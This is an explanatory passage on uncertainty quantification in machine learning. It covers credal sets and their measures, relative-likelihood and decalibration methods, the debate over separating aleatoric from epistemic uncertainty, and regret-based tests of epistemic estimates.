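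A learner can make a cautious prediction directly from such a set. One class dominates another if it is more probable under every distribution in the set, and the learner returns every class that no other class dominates. If the interval for the probability of heads is 0.6 to 0.9, the learner returns only heads, and if it is 0.4 to 0.9, the learner returns both heads and tails.

Researchers working on imprecise probabilities have proposed two ways to split the uncertainty of a credal set. Both measure total uncertainty by the upper entropy, which is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set. For a binary outcome whose probability lies between 0.4 and 0.9, the upper entropy is 1 bit, reached at 0.5.

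In the first split, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest entropy in the set, and epistemic uncertainty is the rest. The lowest entropy is 0.47 bits, at a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

The second split measures epistemic uncertainty first, with the generalised Hartley measure. Ralph Hartley's 1928 measure is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. The generalised version applies it to the probability that the set leaves uncommitted. In the example, heads has a probability of at least 0.4 and tails at least 0.1. The remaining 0.5 could belong to either side. Hartley's measure for two possibilities is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. The aleatoric part is the rest of the total, also 0.50. With two classes, the generalised Hartley measure equals the width of the probability interval.

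| Chance of heads | Total | Split by lowest entropy (aleatoric + epistemic) | Split by Hartley measure (aleatoric + epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 + 0 | 1.00 + 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 + 0.03 | 0.80 + 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 + 0.53 | 0.50 + 0.50 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.47 | 0 + 0.47 | 0.37 + 0.10 |
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0 + 1.00 | 0 + 1.00 |

Neither split is satisfactory. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for every interval that contains 0.5, so it does not distinguish a coin known to be fair from one about which nothing is known. This was the original complaint against averaging. In the first split, the interval from 0.9 to 1 has about sixteen times as much epistemic uncertainty as the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, although it is half as wide, because entropy changes much faster near 1. The second split handles ignorance sensibly but defines aleatoric uncertainty as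 the remainder. In a 2022 comparison of measures for credal sets, Hüllermeier, Sébastien Destercke and Mohammad Hossein Shaker also found it difficult, both in theory and in experiments, to divide total uncertainty soundly.

### Sets that are too wide to learn from

The philosopher Daniel Lassiter raised a more basic objection in 2020, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss in their survey. To express complete ignorance, a set of probabilities should contain every possible prior. A learner would update each prior on the data and keep the resulting set. But however much data the learner sees, some priors are so extreme that they barely change. Suppose a coin lands heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. A prior equivalent to having already seen a billion heads still gives heads a probability of almost 1, and one equivalent to a billion tails gives almost 0. The learner has therefore learned nothing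 from the tosses, because its probabilities for heads still range from almost 0 to almost 1.

Excluding the extreme priors solves this, but it requires a sharp line between the priors that count and those that don't, and any such line looks arbitrary. Lassiter prefers a second-order distribution for this reason.

Hüllermeier's group now builds credal sets without priors, using the same relative likelihood as Senge and colleagues. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) keep every model whose likelihood is at least α times that of the best-fitting model, where the user chooses α between 0 and 1. The credal set for a new input contains the predictions of all these models. Before any data arrive, every model fits equally well, so the set contains every model's prediction. As data arrive, models that explain them poorly drop out, however extreme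 they are.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 6 times in 10. The best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6, and the result is 0.82 times as likely with a fair coin as with that value. The credal set therefore excludes the fair coin when α = 0.9 and includes it when α = 0.8.

This answers the first half of Lassiter's objection but not the second, because α is still a sharp cut-off. For simple models with enough data, a theorem by Samuel Wilks links α to a confidence level. With a single unknown such as θ, α = 0.15 gives roughly a 95% confidence interval, and α = 0.8 gives about a 50% interval. It is doubtful that large neural networks meet the theorem's conditions, so users have to choose α for them by experiment. The 2014 method has no cut-off, since it uses the full range of plausibilities.

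### Finding the plausible networks

Nobody can list all the plausible versions of a neural network. An ordinary ensemble is a poor substitute, because its members are all trained until they fit well and end up close together. Löhr and colleagues therefore train one network as well as they can, then stop training each further network when its relative likelihood reaches a set target, with the targets spread between α and 1.

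The new method also changes the networks' initial predictions. Networks normally start by giving all classes similar probabilities, so the predictions of an untrained ensemble agree and its epistemic uncertainty seems low. In the new method, each network starts by giving almost all the probability to one class, and this class differs between networks. For each class, the lowest and highest probabilities in the ensemble form an interval, and these intervals together define the credal set. The set initially covers every possible distribution, and training shrinks it.

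Löhr and colleagues evaluated the sets by coverage, which is how often the set contains the true distribution, and efficiency, which is 1 minus the average width of the intervals. They needed data with known distributions, so they used datasets in which many people had labelled each item and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. One was ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The others consisted of CIFAR-10 photographs and of MRI scans whose quality radiologists had rated.

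Varying α allowed the method to reach high coverage on all three, but with wider intervals. Most competing methods produced a single fixed trade-off between coverage and efficiency, and the other adjustable one reached only low coverage. On CIFAR-10, the new method achieved both high coverage and high efficiency. Löhr and colleagues present these results as curves and do not name one best setting, since a method with more coverage and less efficiency is not simply better.

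Out-of-distribution detection worked best with a different setting, α = 1. Images of house numbers then had higher epistemic uncertainty than familiar CIFAR-10 images 94.8% of the time, close to the best competitor's 95.7%. This fell to 90.6% with α = 0.8 and to 58.2%, not far above chance, with α = 0.2. A low α admits networks that disagree even about familiar images, so unfamiliar ones stand out less. But at α = 1 all the networks train to about the best likelihood, which makes the ensemble much like an ordinary one. The good detection result is therefore little evidence in favour of wide credal sets. A user who wants both coverage and detection may need two values of α.

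Other studies nevertheless use the method. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses it to build credal sets for testing new measures based on distances between distributions.

### Credal sets from a single network

Training an ensemble takes too much compute for very large models, and is often impossible when the original training data are not available. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, start from one trained network instead. Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a score for each class, called a logit. Decalibration adds the same number t to one class's logit on every training example, which makes that class more probable if t is positive and less probable if it is negative. The further t is from 0, the worse the network fits the data. For each class, the method finds the largest and smallest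 t that keep the relative likelihood above α, then adds each to that class's logit on a new input to get the class's upper and lower probabilities.

Suppose there are two classes and t can range from −0.5 to 0.5. A prediction of 0.70 then becomes an interval from 0.59 to 0.79, and 0.99 becomes an interval from about 0.98 to just over 0.99.

On CIFAR-10, decalibration did better than the ensemble method at high coverage and about as well at moderate coverage. The ensembles were slightly better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but they needed up to ten networks. Hofman and colleagues also applied decalibration to TabPFN, a large model for tabular data, and CLIP, which matches images with text. Choosing which examples to label by TabPFN's epistemic uncertainty improved accuracy faster than choosing at random. CLIP misclassified a ship in a dry dock, but the credal set had wide intervals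 for all classes.

The method's speed comes with a drawback that these tests don't show. The limits on t come from the training data as a whole and are the same for every new input, so the credal set depends only on the probabilities the network originally predicted. Two images with the same predicted probabilities get the same epistemic uncertainty, even if one resembles thousands of training images and the other resembles none. The method would give an interval for EfficientNet's 83% for "typewriter keyboard", but the interval would not show whether the training data had included such pictures. Hofman and colleagues discuss a version that shifts several logits at once. It is harder to compute, and its limits would still be the same for every input.

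The method in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, October 2026) does take the surroundings of each input into account. It compares a new input with the training examples using the network's internal representation of them. Each example counts as evidence for its class, weighted between 0 and 1 by its similarity to the input. The credal set contains every distribution that fits this local evidence at least α times as well as the best-fitting one. With α = 0.8 and evidence split evenly between two classes, each class's probability ranges from 0.20 to 0.80 when the total weight is 1, from 0.40 to 0.60 when it is 10, and from 0.47 to 0.53 when it is 100.

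Löhr and colleagues use these sets for decisions in which the worst outcomes matter more than the average, such as choosing a medical treatment. A common criterion is the average of the worst losses, say the worst 5%. Minimising this average requires predictions that are less confident than the true probabilities justify. In one of their examples, the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but the best prediction is 0.61 and 0.39 when only logarithmic losses above 0.5 (in natural logarithms) count.

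But this calculation requires the true probabilities, which the learner does not have. The new decision rule therefore considers every distribution in the credal set and chooses the prediction whose worst case is least bad. The set is smaller where local evidence is stronger, so the rule nearly follows the best estimate where evidence is strong and guards against many more possibilities where it is scarce. Löhr and colleagues report that the method reliably avoided catastrophic decisions in classification, under changes in the data, and in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), with little loss in average performance.

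## Objections to the division into two kinds, and the replies

Entropy measures and credal sets both assume that the uncertainty in a prediction has two parts worth separating. Since 2025, several researchers, including Hüllermeier's survey co-author Waegeman, have questioned this assumption or the methods that depend on it.

### Two words for too many quantities

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that machine learning researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many more than two things. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of an ensemble's predictions, or the entropy a model's prediction would still have after unlimited data. These can all differ. For example, if a model learns from one hospital's patients and doctors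 use it at another, outcomes may be more random at one hospital than at the other.

"Epistemic uncertainty" can mean uncertainty about a model's parameters, mutual information, or how much predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. These are different quantities. For example, many different settings of a network's weights give the same predictions, so the weights can be very uncertain even when the prediction is not.

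Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision. Someone has to choose an action a before finding out the value of z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) measures how badly the choice turns out. Their uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action under their current beliefs p:

h(p) = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)], with z drawn from p

h is the variance if the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the action is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. The reducible part of the uncertainty is the average amount by which h would fall with more data. That amount depends on the loss, the learning method and how the new data are collected, so all three have to be specified. The irreducible part is what would remain of h after unlimited data.

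This alternative therefore still has a two-part split. It also resembles the scoring-rule measures from Hüllermeier's group, which start from a loss too, but it differs mainly in what counts as reducible. The group's measures define the reducible part as the amount by which the expected loss would fall if the learner were told the true probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues instead use the fall that would follow if the learner received unlimited data and updated on them with its actual, possibly flawed, method. That is closer to an engineer's situation, but nobody has unlimited data, so they recommend paying less attention to the split and estimating the benefit of a limited number of new examples.

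They also argue that mutual information is only an estimate of long-run reducible uncertainty, and often a poor one. For the learner that knows nothing about a coin's chance of heads, θ, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, which is an average over all possible coins. Unlimited tosses would reduce the entropy of the learner's prediction by 0 bits if the coin is fair and by 1 bit if it has two heads.

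For a single toss, however, the same figure is exactly right, because the entropy of the learner's belief about θ falls by 0.28 bits whether the coin lands heads or tails. The match is exact only because this example is symmetric, but Bickford Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of simple models that allow exact calculation, with between 1 and 1,000 observations and 50 random seeds. Mutual information was closer to what the next observation would reveal about the parameters than to the long-run fall in predictive entropy.

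This may explain why mutual information works in active learning, where each round adds only a few labels. In their active-learning experiments, choosing examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by predictive entropy, even though predictive entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run reduction. They do not claim this holds in every setting.

### Conflicting definitions, and conversations

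Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, list seven schools of thought on the two kinds of uncertainty and argue that some contradict each other. One conflict concerns models that are too simple. Suppose again that 30% of patients with certain measurements have a disease, but that the best straight-line rule predicts 40%, however much data is used to fit it. With squared error, the expected loss is 0.22, of which 0.21 comes from the randomness of the outcome and 0.01 from the line's error.

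Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the loss that the best model in the class would still have even with unlimited data, so they count the whole 0.22 as aleatoric. Others count only the randomness of the outcome, so they treat the 0.01 that a curved model could remove as epistemic. The choice matters in practice because an engineer who regards the 0.01 as irreducible may never try a better model.

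In their survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman count the 0.01 as epistemic. But Kirchhof and colleagues point out that Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman later required epistemic uncertainty to disappear with unlimited data. The 0.01 would remain, so that requirement would make it aleatoric. The best reply is that the requirement only makes sense when the model class contains the true probabilities, and in that case the 0.01 would not arise.

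Another of their examples is a learner evenly split between "certainly yes" and "certainly no". They argue that its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible when measured by disagreement, but close to zero under the axioms of Wimmer and colleagues. The second claim is mistaken, because those axioms do not let the even split score lower than complete ignorance. Measuring disagreement still conflicts with counting the models that remain possible, but this conflict doesn't follow from the axioms.

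Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a 2024 benchmark by Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues, in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They conclude that the estimates capture the same uncertainty in practice. But the true quantities may be correlated too. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues measured both on photographs that had each been labelled by about fifty people, and found a correlation of 0.87. This may be because networks make most of their mistakes on ambiguous pictures.

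The objection is strongest for chatbots. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. More training would not settle the date from that question alone, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. But the chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means, which makes it epistemic. If the user doesn't know, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman already accept that adding a feature to a table of data can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other, because it changes the setting. Kirchhof and colleagues reply that a chatbot's input is always a string of text, so the set of possible inputs stays the same throughout the conversation. One can still define the setting by stating whether the system may ask questions. The classification then depends on that choice, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman never claimed that it was absolute.

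Kirchhof and colleagues propose three directions for research on such systems:

- detecting when the user has left out information or has not made the task clear;
- choosing follow-up questions that resolve the uncertainty without wearying the user;
- explaining the remaining uncertainty in words, including which answers are possible and what would decide between them.

Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that more than half of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous. In another study, GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised ambiguous questions with only 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That model is several generations old, so its score is no guide to current systems. More training would not remove the ambiguity, because only the user knows which meaning was intended. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two traditional terms remain useful in training, especially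 for choosing which examples to label. They also accept that numbers are better than words when another program has to act on the uncertainty.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025), which Hüllermeier co-authored with Walha, Gruber and others, applies the two-part split to language models. The method generates several clarifications of a question and a few answers to each. If the answers change with the clarification, the question was probably ambiguous. If they vary even when the question is clear, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer it.

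Walha and colleagues compare answers by meaning, because comparing their wording would count two phrasings of the same answer as a disagreement. They measure how similar the answers are and compute the von Neumann entropy of these similarities, a version of entropy from quantum physics. For two answers with similarity s, it is the ordinary entropy of the probabilities (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers (s = 0) give 1 bit, two equivalent ones (s = 1) give 0, and s = 0.6 gives 0.72.

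Walha and colleagues report that their estimates outperform existing methods on standard benchmarks, though they require generating many answers for every question. The results show that dividing uncertainty into two kinds can be useful for language models, but they don't settle whether the uncertainty from an ambiguous question counts as irreducible when the system could ask the user what they meant.

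### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, accept the distinction but argue that common methods measure it wrongly. They start from the bias-variance decomposition. Imagine training a network many times, each time on a new dataset of the same size and from a new random starting point. For squared error, the average error on a given input is

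expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise, the randomness of the outcome, is aleatoric. Bias is the gap between the networks' average prediction and the true mean, and variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around their average. Both are epistemic, because knowing the true relation would eliminate them.

An ensemble's disagreement reflects only the scatter. Suppose the true mean is 10 and the noise has a variance of 1, while the networks predict 12 on average with a variance of 0.5. The true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 and the true epistemic uncertainty is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. But a network usually learns the size of the noise from its own errors, and it cannot separate the noise from its own mistakes. Its noise estimate will average 1 + 4 + 0.5 = 5.5. The ensemble will therefore report 5.5 as aleatoric and only 0.5 as epistemic. (The formula printed in the February 2026 preprint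 would give 6.5, because it counts the noise twice.)

The survey treated the model uncertainty of deep networks as negligible because these networks can represent almost any relation. Jiménez and colleagues reply that this flexibility does not remove bias. Training on limited data requires regularisation, which stops a network from fitting every detail of the data and so pulls its predictions away from the truth.

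Ensembles also miss part of the variance. Their members usually learn from the same dataset and differ only in random choices such as the starting weights, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much the predictions would change with a different dataset.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated both problems in a simulation with a single input x between 0 and 1. The true curve oscillates about seven and a half times below x = 0.4 and is smooth above it. The standard deviation of the noise is x², so it is 0.04 at x = 0.2 and 0.81 at x = 0.9. They trained an ensemble of 10 networks on one dataset. For comparison, they generated 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each.

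The ensemble failed to learn the rapid waves on the left. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty there was high, although the data had almost no noise, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, although its predictions were clearly wrong. The epistemic estimate was also below the variance of the 200 networks. Estimates from the other methods tested, including ensembles whose members each learn from a resampled version of the data, were also below this variance. The same problems appeared on a real regression dataset.

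A Bayesian might object to the comparison with 200 networks, because uncertainty given the observed data need not equal the variation across hypothetical datasets. But this objection doesn't answer the point about bias. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, for example on held-out data. Their results count against the methods more than against the distinction, because a method can overstate aleatoric uncertainty only if there is a correct amount of it, and in the simulation that amount is known.

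### The defence, and the example of a pendulum

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*, a NeurIPS 2026 position paper listed by MCML. One of its arguments appears in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, a workshop paper from the same group (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, June 2026). The argument is that standard probability distributions capture only aleatoric uncertainty, so representing epistemic uncertainty requires something else, such as a second-order distribution.

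The workshop paper limits this argument to cases where the truth is itself a distribution, as in ordinary supervised learning. The state of a dynamical system, which changes over time according to a rule, may instead have one definite value. Someone who doesn't know a pendulum's exact starting angle can express that uncertainty with an ordinary distribution over angles, if the probabilities stand for degrees of belief.

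The pendulum also shows that the classification depends on assumptions. If it starts from a fixed angle that we measured imprecisely, our uncertainty about the angle is epistemic, and a better sensor would reduce it. If a person releases it by hand, slightly differently each time, and we want to predict the next swing, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Sale and colleagues conclude that one must state the task, the quantity of interest and the modelling assumptions before classifying any uncertainty.

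They also say the usefulness of the split depends on the task, which is a more qualified position than the word "indispensable" suggests. Their clearest case is control, where a system chooses actions. A controller can reduce epistemic uncertainty by trying an action to learn how a machine responds, but it can only allow for random disturbances, not reduce them.

An example from Sale and colleagues supports the complaint that the terms have several meanings. In some systems, certain features of the state never affect the measurements, so more measurements cannot reduce the uncertainty about them. They still call this uncertainty epistemic because the state has a definite value. The label is defensible, since a different sensor might reduce the uncertainty, but "due to ignorance" and "reducible with more data" are not the same property.

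### Testing estimates without knowing the truth

These disputes are hard to settle with better data, because ordinary datasets record outcomes but not their probabilities. Researchers usually have no true uncertainty to compare an estimate with, so they judge estimates by how well they work in some task.

The accuracy-rejection curve is a common tool for evaluating uncertainty scores. Suppose a model classifies ten images and gets seven right, and the three errors rank first, second and fourth when the images are ordered from most to least uncertain. Accuracy is 70% if the model answers every time. If it rejects the two most uncertain images, it gets seven of the remaining eight right, or 87.5%. If it rejects the four most uncertain, it gets all six of the others right. Rejecting images at random would leave accuracy at 70% on average, so a steeper curve indicates a better uncertainty score.

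But such curves test total uncertainty. For example, suppose a model predicts the risk of disease for two patients and is judged by squared error. The first patient has a 50% risk and the model predicts 50%. The second has a 10% risk and the model predicts 40%. The expected losses are 0.25 and 0.18, so the model should decline to answer for the first patient before the second, even though its prediction for the first is correct and half of the second patient's expected loss comes from its mistake.

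Paplhám and colleagues, who include Hüllermeier, propose testing measures of epistemic uncertainty by how well they identify this avoidable part, called the regret, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. In the example, the regret is 0 for the first patient and 0.09 for the second. Mutual information is a Bayesian learner's estimate of its regret under logarithmic loss, so the test checks mutual information against the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

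They show that the other usual tests measure something different. The best score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs is the probability of the input under the unfamiliar source divided by its probability under the familiar one. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels or on the model's errors. In active learning, the best next example is the one whose label would most improve the retrained model across all inputs. A very unusual input can have high regret and still be a poor choice, because correcting the model's prediction for it improves almost no other predictions.

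To calculate the regret, Paplhám and colleagues took the true probabilities from repeated human labels, as Löhr and colleagues had done. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs. The DCIC collection covers subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL contains guesses of people's ages from their faces. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by each test and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

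| Agreement with the regret ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection, similar images | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Out-of-distribution detection, very different images | 0.04 | not separated | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Random variation doesn't explain the low values on CIFAR-10H, because repeating the regret test with a different random seed gave a correlation of 0.93. The medians exclude three of the eight DCIC datasets because their rankings were unstable.

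Paplhám and colleagues also tried using the true regret, which a perfect estimator would give, to choose which examples to label. On the DCIC datasets, networks trained on one label per image did about 4% worse when examples were chosen this way than when they were chosen at random. On APPA-REAL, true regret did better than random choice but generally worse than standard scores such as entropy. A method that estimates regret perfectly can therefore still fail an active-learning test.

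Selective prediction agreed closely with the regret test because, on most of these datasets, the predictions with the highest expected loss also had the highest regret. This was less true on some datasets when the networks learned from all the annotators' answers and came closer to the true probabilities. On one set of tree images, the agreement fell to 0.25.

The regret test also detects the bias that ensembles miss, because it compares predictions with the best possible ones rather than with each other. But it needs several labels for each input, so it can be used as a benchmark but not to check a model in everyday use. It also treats disagreement between annotators as chance, although some of it may come from carelessness.

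Finally, Paplhám and colleagues prove that separating the two kinds can be useful when a model may decline to answer. Suppose a user wants to limit both the expected loss and the regret on the inputs that the model accepts. The best rule is to reject the inputs with the highest values of

(1 − λ) · aleatoric + λ · epistemic

where λ lies between 1/2 and 1 and depends on the limits. At 1/2 the rule ranks inputs by total uncertainty, and at 1 by epistemic uncertainty alone.

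Current methods gain little from combining their two uncertainty estimates. On a scale from 0 for the best possible rejection rules to 1 for random ones, the typical method scored 0.40 and 0.28 on two datasets where expected loss and regret clearly differed. Combining the two estimates reduced the distance from the best rules by only 4% and 9%, compared with using the better one alone.
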